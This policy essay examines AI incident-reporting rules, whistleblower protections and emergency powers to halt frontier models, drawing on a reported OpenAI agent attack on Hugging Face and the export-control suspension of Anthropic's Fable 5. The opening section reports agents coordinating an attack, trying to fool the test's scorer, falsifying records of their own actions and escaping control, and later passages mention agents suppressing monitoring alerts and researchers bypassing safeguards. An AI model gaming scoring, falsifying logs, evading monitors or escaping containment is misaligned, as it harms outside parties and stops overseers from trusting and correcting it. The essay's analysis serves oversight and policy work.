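OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but the investigators found that they could already produce them. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

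That finding bears directly on whether SB 53 required a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Outsiders learned the answer in late August, and only because OpenAI had chosen to let them look. Lawyers could still argue about whether a report was required, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer more than the company's monitors. But a law that requires a report only after someone has established deception will miss cases in which an investigation would have established it.

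The investigation was narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the signs in May and the quality of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that some of their editing decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. When the reports came out, OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR has since argued that investigators need to run the models themselves, see complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

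The episode did change people's estimates of the danger. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one investigator used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### When a report would have been due

Reporting deadlines generally run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so the due date depends on what counts as discovery. The table shows when a report would have been due under each of four possible moments of discovery.

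| Start of the clock | What OpenAI staff had found | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Unauthorised communication and internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity linked to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

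If the clock starts on 20 July, a report under either deadline comes too late to give any warning, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before that date and OpenAI's public account came out before either deadline. If the clock starts on 27 June, the report is due eleven days before the attack under the 72-hour rule and on the second day of the attack under the 15-day rule.

The state laws would almost certainly not have required a report in May or June, because nobody had been hurt. The European Code might have required one by 25 July, five days after OpenAI made the connection, though it is unclear how far the Code applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have come closer to providing an early warning, since it counts a loss of control even when nobody is injured. Officials and companies could still have disagreed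 over whether a few agents reaching the internet amounted to a loss of control.

Representative Trahan's November revision of the bill would also require developers to report near misses and incidents they should have known about. The events of 27 June and 5 July were near misses in the ordinary sense of the term. The "should have known" requirement could cover late May, when one team had seen something important but the people who would have filed a report had not heard of it. It also removes the advantage a company would otherwise gain by not looking for incidents.

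OpenAI now wants California to widen SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This requirement would cover the break-in, but perhaps not the earlier trouble inside OpenAI's own network, when a warning would have been most useful.

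An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because somebody would still have had to read it, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the test. OpenAI's responders knew more than any official would have, and they let the test continue.

### What aviation learned about near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

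The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report near misses, but many distrusted a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA has since received well over a million reports. People seem to report more readily when the recipient cannot punish them and when reporting gives them some protection.

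AI developers could use a similar intermediary, but removing names would protect them much less because there are only about five frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Anyone in the industry could identify the company from a report that a large laboratory lost control of a model during a hacking test. The FAA can also encourage pilots to report by promising not to take their licences. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so a regulator has no penalty of its own to waive.

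Aviation also has a long record of accidents, so analysts have some idea which kinds of near miss tend to lead to a crash. Nobody knows how often an AI model that escapes from a test would cause a disaster. The first AI incident reports would mainly help officials learn which incidents deserve attention.

### When a danger breaks no law

Engineers can report problems that their company does not. Most employees of frontier developers work under California law, which protects people who report a violation of a law or regulation. Winter and Bullock point out that an AI model could endanger the public without any such violation, because few laws cover the technology. For example, it would probably have been legal to release a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos without warning, though this could have done a lot of harm.

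SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" them. If an engineer who maintained OpenAI's internal software had seen the agents' activity in late May and written to the state, the engineer might have had no protection under this rule or under one that covers reports of lawbreaking. Assessing catastrophic risk was not part of the engineer's job, and it would have been hard at that point to name a law that OpenAI had broken.

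The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would close most of this gap. It would forbid retaliation against people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. The European Union has the same gap. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not people who report dangers that violate no EU law.

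Winter and Bullock accept that some disgruntled former employees would bring weak lawsuits. That burden is small, and the bill would require almost nothing of a company that doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers. Employees may also misjudge a risk or reveal a trade secret, so there is good reason to protect disclosures to an agency before disclosures to the press. The protection is most useful if the agency can tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

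### Why companies stay silent

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Boone also reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers could conclude from this that it is safer to publish less.

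The same lawsuit shows how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, about a third. OpenAI has still been more open than some of its competitors. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's account, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had had no incidents.

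Penalties for failing to report an incident have to exceed the cost of reporting it. Suppose a report would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the penalty for not reporting is a single fine of $1 million, a company that cares only about money will keep quiet even if it is sure to be caught. If the fine is instead $1 million a day, and there is an even chance that officials discover the incident after 60 days, the expected fine is $30 million and the company will report.

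A legislature could also make reporting less risky by barring officials from using a prompt and complete report as the basis for a fine, while leaving victims such as Hugging Face free to sue for their losses. This would be a partial version of aviation's arrangement. The protection should not cover a company that hid earlier warnings, or companies could gain protection by reporting at the last moment.

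### Too many reports and too few readers

Including near misses in incident reports could produce more reports than anyone can use. If a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month and an agent tries something forbidden in one of every 100,000, that developer alone will have 100 events to report each month. Most will be harmless, such as an agent looking up an answer it should have worked out.

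Arnold and Llerena suggest quick notice of the few severe incidents and periodic reports on the rest, which companies could combine and anonymise. An incident might sensibly count as severe if an agent got past a security control. The developer would then send a short notice within 72 hours and details later. It would report lesser incidents as a quarterly count. The notices would give officials time to act, and the count would help them estimate the danger. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator adjust the categories, since a surprising event may become routine within a year.

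Collecting reports achieves little if nobody analyses them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years, 85 of them very close. The FAA already had this data. A later aviation bill, published by GovInfo, includes a section on notifying officials of close encounters and analysing the data.

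California could easily repeat this mistake. Its reports go to an office that mainly manages disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In August, the chair of the Assembly committee on privacy said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Some state laws also restrict what officials can share about models that companies use internally. Winter and Bullock would send detailed reports to a federal agency, because states generally can't handle them securely or make much use of them. CAISI is the obvious recipient, but it would need more staff. Until Congress creates a federal reporting duty, states could at least change their laws so that an emergency office can forward a report to CAISI on the day it arrives.

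## Emergency powers to stop a model

An incident report helps only if somebody can act on it, and some dangers would leave no time to pass a law first. An emergency power lets a named official stop or limit a model immediately and justify the decision afterwards. The United States has no such power designed for AI, but in June 2026 the government used an export control law to stop a leading model.

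### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon soon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

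The government learned of this and called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. The two sides disagree about the calls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that in the first call the government gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

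At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic immediately needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

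Lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter, because the department uses it to inform one company privately that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

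In a second letter on 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. According to DW, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the release to such commitments.

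The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the first letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had told companies in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under the law. The letter also applied to everyone, although the military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia.

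An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled. Courts rarely settle such questions in eighteen days, so the department could lift the controls before a court ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

### The price of improvising

The government acted quickly, three days after the models came out. The order did harm because it was broad, and perhaps also because the government misjudged the danger.

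The concern was hacking, but the order restricted access by nationality because export law distinguishes people that way. Under its terms, an American planning to hack a bank could have kept his access, but a Canadian translator could not. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. If security work made up 5 per cent of Fable 5's use, stopping only that work for the same eighteen days would have done roughly a twentieth of the damage.

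Whether the danger justified any order is much less clear. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that no American order could reach. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. Administration officials, however, believed the bypass unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Export law did not require the department to get that assessment before sending the letter.

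A prepared government would not have saved all eighteen days, because Anthropic would still have needed time to train the classifier and let officials test it. The saving would have come from a narrower order and perhaps a better decision about whether to issue one. Fortune (2026) reported during the talks that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. But the government had not published its conditions, so the company had to find out in private meetings what would be enough. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

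One case can't show how much harm improvising usually does. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm. Anthropic also obeyed at once, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused and gone to court. The case doesn't show how disruptive it would be to stop a training run. It also doesn't show whether the order prevented an attack, since no attack would have followed either a needless order or a timely one.

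### Two bills compared

On the day the government used an improvised power to stop Anthropic's newest product, the company said in a statement that it supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two House bills from July set out such a power in detail.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July 2026 version) | AI Kill Switch Act |
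|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| What an order can stop | Developing, releasing or internally using a model, in whole or in part | Running a model that the company offers to others, or access to it |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | None required |
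| Duration | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Appeal within the department | Decision within 30 days of an application | Decision within 5 days of a petition |
| Appeal to a court | After a final order, or earlier on constitutional grounds | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but only with a new finding each time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, whereas Anthropic had no such conditions to work from in June. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions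 or the danger passed.

The Secretary could also issue a narrow order that restricted only particular users, purposes or channels of access, or that forbade use of a model only while it lacked a certain safeguard. So the department could have told Anthropic to block security work on Fable 5 until it had repaired the classifier, without affecting other users.

The trigger requires an "imminent" risk, but the disaster itself could be years away. The House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model with a small but material chance of helping someone build a biological weapon in 2029 could arguably meet the definition today. The bill could avoid this by requiring that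 the disaster be likely within a set period, such as six months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has nearly the opposite problem, because Homeland Security could act only after an incident. An incident means that a model interferes with an order to shut it down, hides something from a monitoring system, escapes control, or does unintended harm that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. The Amazon researchers' discovery would probably not have qualified, because people had tricked the model and nobody had been hurt. The bill also excludes "structured testing", which may leave out the Hugging Face break-in. But it defines escaping control very broadly, as pursuing a goal that the model's developer or operator did not intend. That could arguably include an agent that deletes the wrong files. The bill would require an order to be proportionate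 to the incident, which limits the harm from a loose definition but leaves officials a lot of discretion.

The bill would cover models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Unlike Section 8, it would not clearly cover a model that a company uses only internally. That difference could matter if developers do not release their most capable models.

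The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure, more than five times a $20 million daily fine. A company might pay the fine for a while if it thought stopping would cost more. The FRONTIER Act adds prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who willfully violates an order, which executives would probably take more seriously.

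Other proposals are less developed. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released on 19 November, includes a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The day before, California published recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither summary specifies what evidence would meet the standard, so an official would have to decide under pressure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations in September over a power to block releases. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

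### An order needs a switch

An official can order a company to stop a model, but the company needs a technical means to do it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies have one. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely.

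Some companies have already built much of this. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop the model output for a task running on the company's own computers within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping the output also stops agents working elsewhere, because an agent needs the model to choose each step. It would not stop an agent that had copied the model's weights to another computer, or ordinary software that an agent had left running on somebody else's network.

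Thirty-five seconds is very short compared with the time people take to decide to halt a model. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. If that took two days, cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to 5 would make almost no difference. Faster switches help mainly when a company's own staff or monitoring tools can use them without waiting for a government.

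In the June episode, Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everybody within hours but could not turn it off only for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig afterwards advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a repeat of the same order less disruptive, but they would require asking millions of people for identity documents. Switches that work by type of use seem a better investment. Anthropic's classifiers already work this way. When they block a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead.

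Falling back to an older model would also reduce the harm of a complete stop. The Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are easy to test. Bureau of AI recommends that companies record who can disable a system, how long it takes and what breaks downstream, then run a live drill where they can. A government could require a yearly drill at a quiet hour without restricting anyone for more than a few minutes.

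### How a government could abuse the power

Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their programme because of the risk of abuse. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department.

That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. In early June, Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to change the designation, and a court case was still unresolved on 11 June (Fortune, 2026). The export-control letter arrived the next day.

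This history led some people to suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out, as Just Security noted at the time. The evidence is mixed. A different department sent the letter, after Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only concern. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference came from the models, the phone calls or the older quarrel. When officials stop a product on secret evidence, a company that has angered the government will always have reason to suspect that it was singled out.

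The case against an emergency power does not depend on that suspicion being right. To work quickly, such a power has to skip some of the checks that normally protect people from their government. The evidence will often be technical, classified or both, so journalists and rival companies can't easily judge it. The few frontier developers all want contracts, permits or favourable rules from the same administration, so a threat to use the power may be enough to make them comply. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public at the start of June, a bad time for any company to lose its newest product. An official who could stop that product for 45 days could ask for many things unrelated to safety, and if the company gave in, there would be no order for a court to review.

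An emergency power could also concentrate power in the government itself, because a stop need not apply to everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for partners that the government had approved. There was a reasonable security case for starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but the same procedure would let an administration give the strongest models to friendly companies and agencies first and keep them from its critics. Section 8 permits orders that apply only to "particular persons", and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the Secretary could find a model too dangerous for the public while officials kept using it.

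### Would a purpose-built power be safer?

Supporters of the bills can reply that governments already have such powers. One official sent the June letter privately, under a law with no provisions specific to AI models, and the letter had no end date. A new power with a narrow trigger, an expiry date and court review would improve on that. This is a good argument in principle and the main reason to consider an emergency power as part of a hedge, but the July bills only partly meet those conditions.

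Expiry dates help because they oblige the government to act again if it wants a restriction to continue, but an order can still do harm before it expires. A provisional order followed by one final order would last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. The best closed models are only about three months ahead of the best open-weight ones on general ability, so a developer could lose its whole lead before the first renewal. The Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to renew it. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, though its sponsors could easily add one.

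Court review would come late. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office emphasises that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying an order. But that burden applies in the department's own hearing, where an officer chosen by the Secretary may preside. There, the Secretary would need only "adequate evidence". No court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a developer could never bring that challenge. The June episode would have fitted easily within those 45 days. A developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, but that wouldn't help a company that thought officials had the facts wrong.

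This delay seems unnecessary. Under the bill, a final order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the judge suspended it. Congress could apply the same rule to provisional orders and allow challenges from the first day. The model would stay off while the judge read the evidence, in a closed session if necessary. The judge might wrongly release a dangerous model, but that risk also exists after 45 days.

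The bill's requirement for technical evidence has a gap as well. Before a final order, the Secretary would have to assess the model using any relevant methods the department had published, but could skip the assessment if there were none. A department that wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason to publish nothing. Congress could close the gap by requiring an assessment from CAISI in every case and requiring the Secretary to explain any disagreement with it.

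The reply depends most on whether the new power would replace the old ones. In the earlier test for preparation, m stands for the expected harm from misuse that a new capacity adds. Suppose the expected harm from misuse is 4 for the government's existing powers over AI and would be 3 for a carefully limited new power. If the new power replaces the old ones, m is −1, and the statute makes the country safer from its own officials. If the government keeps both, m could be as high as 3, because an official could choose whichever power had fewer checks.

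Section 8 is meant to replace the old powers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through that section, and a developer could sue to block any attempt to bypass it. But officials could still use the old powers on other grounds. The June letter relied on the risk that a model would reach foreign military intelligence services, and the next Secretary could write the same letter without mentioning catastrophe. Anthropic could argue that the stated ground was a pretext, but its model would stay off while it tried to persuade a court. The Kill Switch Act has no clause limiting the old powers, so it would add a new power and leave the existing ones in place.

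Congress could widen the clause to cover any order that restricts a model because of what it can do. That would weaken the hedge somewhat, since a government might need one of the old powers if an unforeseen danger arose or a court struck down the new one. A reasonable compromise would keep the old powers but apply the same expiry dates and right to a hearing whenever officials used them against an AI model. None of these rules would stop officials from making threats in private, but requiring them to report to Congress any request to delay or withdraw a model, as well as any formal order, would make such threats harder to hide.

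### Stopping too often

An honest official could misuse the power too. Ministers have a reason to stop too many models, because they may have to explain a disaster if they leave a dangerous one running but only some angry customers if they stop a harmless one. If the power exists, people will also ask after every alarming report why nobody used it.

AI models will prompt many alarming reports. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make safeguards that can't be bypassed, and that applying the June standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its published tests suggest that some bypasses expose only abilities that many other models already have. It has proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and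 how easily others could find it. Such a scale could give officials a defensible reason not to act on a minor finding, although someone other than the companies should set the thresholds.

Making orders narrower has a drawback, because officials will use a power more readily when each order does less harm. If a mistaken order under export law does 20 units of harm and one under a better-targeted power does 5, the new power would do more total harm once officials made more than four times as many mistakes with it. That is plausible, since the government sent one such letter in June, and a department with its own emergency office might find four or five occasions a year. Prompt publication would help to restrain overuse. Section 8 would require the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days, but to publish only final orders, so the public might never see the reasons for short-term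 orders.

The right amount of caution also depends on what the order would stop. Nobody can recall published weights, so wrongly allowing their release is a permanent mistake, whereas wrongly blocking it for 45 days only delays it. Congress could therefore reasonably require less evidence to delay the release of weights than to switch off a model that people already use. Section 8 would let the Secretary block such a release, since its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying, but it sets the same standard for both. The Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models that companies offer as a service, so it might not cover published weights unless Homeland Security widened the definitions.

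## Which measures would be worth having if the risk proved low

Frontier models may never cause a disaster that a restriction would have prevented. In that case, an emergency power to restrict them would have been no use, and a government that had spent money and political effort preparing would want to have gained something else from it.

### Worth doing anyway

In climate policy, a no-regrets measure is one whose benefits at least equal its cost to society, not counting any benefit from slowing climate change. This definition comes from the *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Insulating a draughty house can be a no-regrets measure, because lower heating bills may pay for the work even if carbon dioxide is harmless.

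Cheap insurance, by contrast, loses money if the risk proves low. A family that insures its house against fire loses the premium in every year without a fire, and most families never get their money back. The economist Charles Manski compares climate policy to this kind of insurance in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), adding that nobody would sell insurance if people could predict the future. The early hedge in Yohe's climate model also lost money when it proved unneeded, about $12 billion on average.

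Someone certain that AI will never cause a catastrophe should still want the no-regrets measures, but should refuse the insurance at any price. The IPCC separated the two arguments for the same reason, holding that measures beyond no-regrets ones need a further justification, such as the risk of net damage or an aversion to risk.

To include this distinction in the earlier test for preparation, let b be the ordinary benefit of a measure, the part that arrives even if the danger doesn't. The measure is no-regrets if b is at least as large as k + m, the holding cost plus the expected harm from misuse. Otherwise it is insurance with a premium of k + m − b. In the worked example k + m was 3, so an ordinary benefit of 1 would cut the premium from 3 to 2 and the break-even chance of danger from 4.3 to 2.9 per cent.

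People tend to apply the "no-regrets" label too generously. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* (2001) notes that most studies left out some side effects and some implementation costs. It also mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not close off even better outcomes later.

Any measure that pays for itself also raises the question of why nobody has taken it already. Economic models that assume markets work efficiently show no such measures. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that markets often fail, and that some benefits go to people who don't pay for them. AI has similar failures. For example, a company that reports an accident helps its competitors' customers avoid the same one, but bears the embarrassment alone.

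### Two kinds of low risk

In one low-risk future, models keep improving without ever causing a catastrophe, but they still cause accidents and people misuse them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, suggests assuming that such accidents are inevitable. He borrows the idea from Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will have some accidents whatever safety devices people add. Jackson's examples include AI agents that wiped companies' code or leaked sensitive information. He thinks a single incident could cost anywhere from millions to billions of dollars, which is still well short of a national catastrophe.

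Winter and Bullock concede that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI reaches a plateau and transformative systems are clearly not coming. They probably concede slightly too much, because today's models would remain in use, including ones that can already attack a web browser without human help. If open-weight models kept catching up, within a year or so anyone could download a model as capable as the best. A restriction would achieve very little by then, but hospitals and power companies would still have to defend themselves.

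Nobody could recognise a plateau in AI capabilities straight away, because the start of one looks much like a slow year. A government would therefore have to keep paying for its preparations for some time after they stopped being useful. There is little sign of a plateau so far, since the best closed models kept getting better at hacking between the spring and autumn of 2026.

### The five candidates

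The candidates differ a good deal in what they would offer in these two futures.

| Measure | Models improve, with ordinary accidents and misuse | Progress stops | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Users and insurers learn what goes wrong | Almost as useful | No-regrets, if people outside government can learn from the reports |
| Testing | Defenders get more time, and agencies buy better systems | Useful, but a smaller team would do | Probably no-regrets at a moderate size |
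| Chip tracking | Export law is easier to enforce | Useful while the export law still has a purpose | No-regrets only for people who want the export law |
| Compute reports | Better statistics | Very little | Cheap insurance |
| Emergency powers | Very little | Nothing | A loss, unless they replace worse powers |

**Incident reporting** has the strongest case for being worth having even if the risk proved low. What is now known about AI accidents comes mostly from the news. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the public AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. They also find that strikingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI.

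An insurer can't set a sensible price from an incomplete record of accidents. Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI agent, and each year 20 of them have an accident that costs $500,000. A premium of $10,000 per company would cover the claims. If only four of the accidents reached the newspapers, an insurer that relied on news reports would charge $2,000 and lose $8 million a year. A cautious insurer would guess high or refuse cover, so even careful companies would overpay or go uninsured.

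Current reporting laws would do little about this. They cover only the most serious incidents at a few frontier developers, whereas most ordinary accidents happen to those developers' customers, and the reports California receives are not public. To get the ordinary benefit, an agency would also have to accept reports from businesses that use AI and publish summaries without names. Neither addition is expensive, and whistleblower protection costs even less.

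**Testing** helps computer defence fairly directly, because officials who know what a new model can break into can tell utilities and hospitals what to repair first. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of government control over AI, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) they accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. They doubt that better hacking tools call for much stronger government intervention, and point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by bombarding it with unexpected inputs. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became standard defensive tools partly because defenders could use them too, on systems they knew better than any attacker did.

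The evidence from public purchasing is mostly cautionary. New York City launched a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that gave businesses advice to break the law. A tester could have caught this at little expense, but CAISI's present work would not have, because a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether it answers questions about the city's labour rules correctly. Some of the testing budget would have to go to these more routine questions.

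A larger CAISI costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion incident every ten years. Incidents of that size are plausible given Jackson's range, though nobody has shown that government tests would prevent them. More testing has broad political support, at least in public. Winter and Bullock note that the companies, civil society and President Trump's AI Action Plan all favour it, yet Congress has treated bills to set up a federal testing regime as symbolic.

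**Chip tracking** already has supporters who want it for other reasons. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to consider putting anti-smuggling software on advanced chips sent to Malaysia, and suggested faster customs clearance for chips that had it. His stated reasons were American leadership in AI and business opportunities in Southeast Asia. Tracking could help enforce many existing export rules. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rules also restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo. According to Tavenner, the chips thought to have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 are equivalent to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

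The benefit of better enforcement is hard to price. When a smuggler diverts a chip, the manufacturer has usually been paid, so the loss is whatever strategic advantage the export law was meant to protect. People who think the law is a mistake will see better enforcement as a harm. If AI progress stopped, China would probably catch up using the chips it already had, and the law would lose much of its purpose.

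This makes it risky to present tracking purely as a trade measure. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends looking for AI safety policies that also serve other political goals, but only if they genuinely serve them. Presenting tracking purely as a trade measure would be dishonest, and a measure justified only by its help to export controls will lose its support when a president decides to sell more chips.

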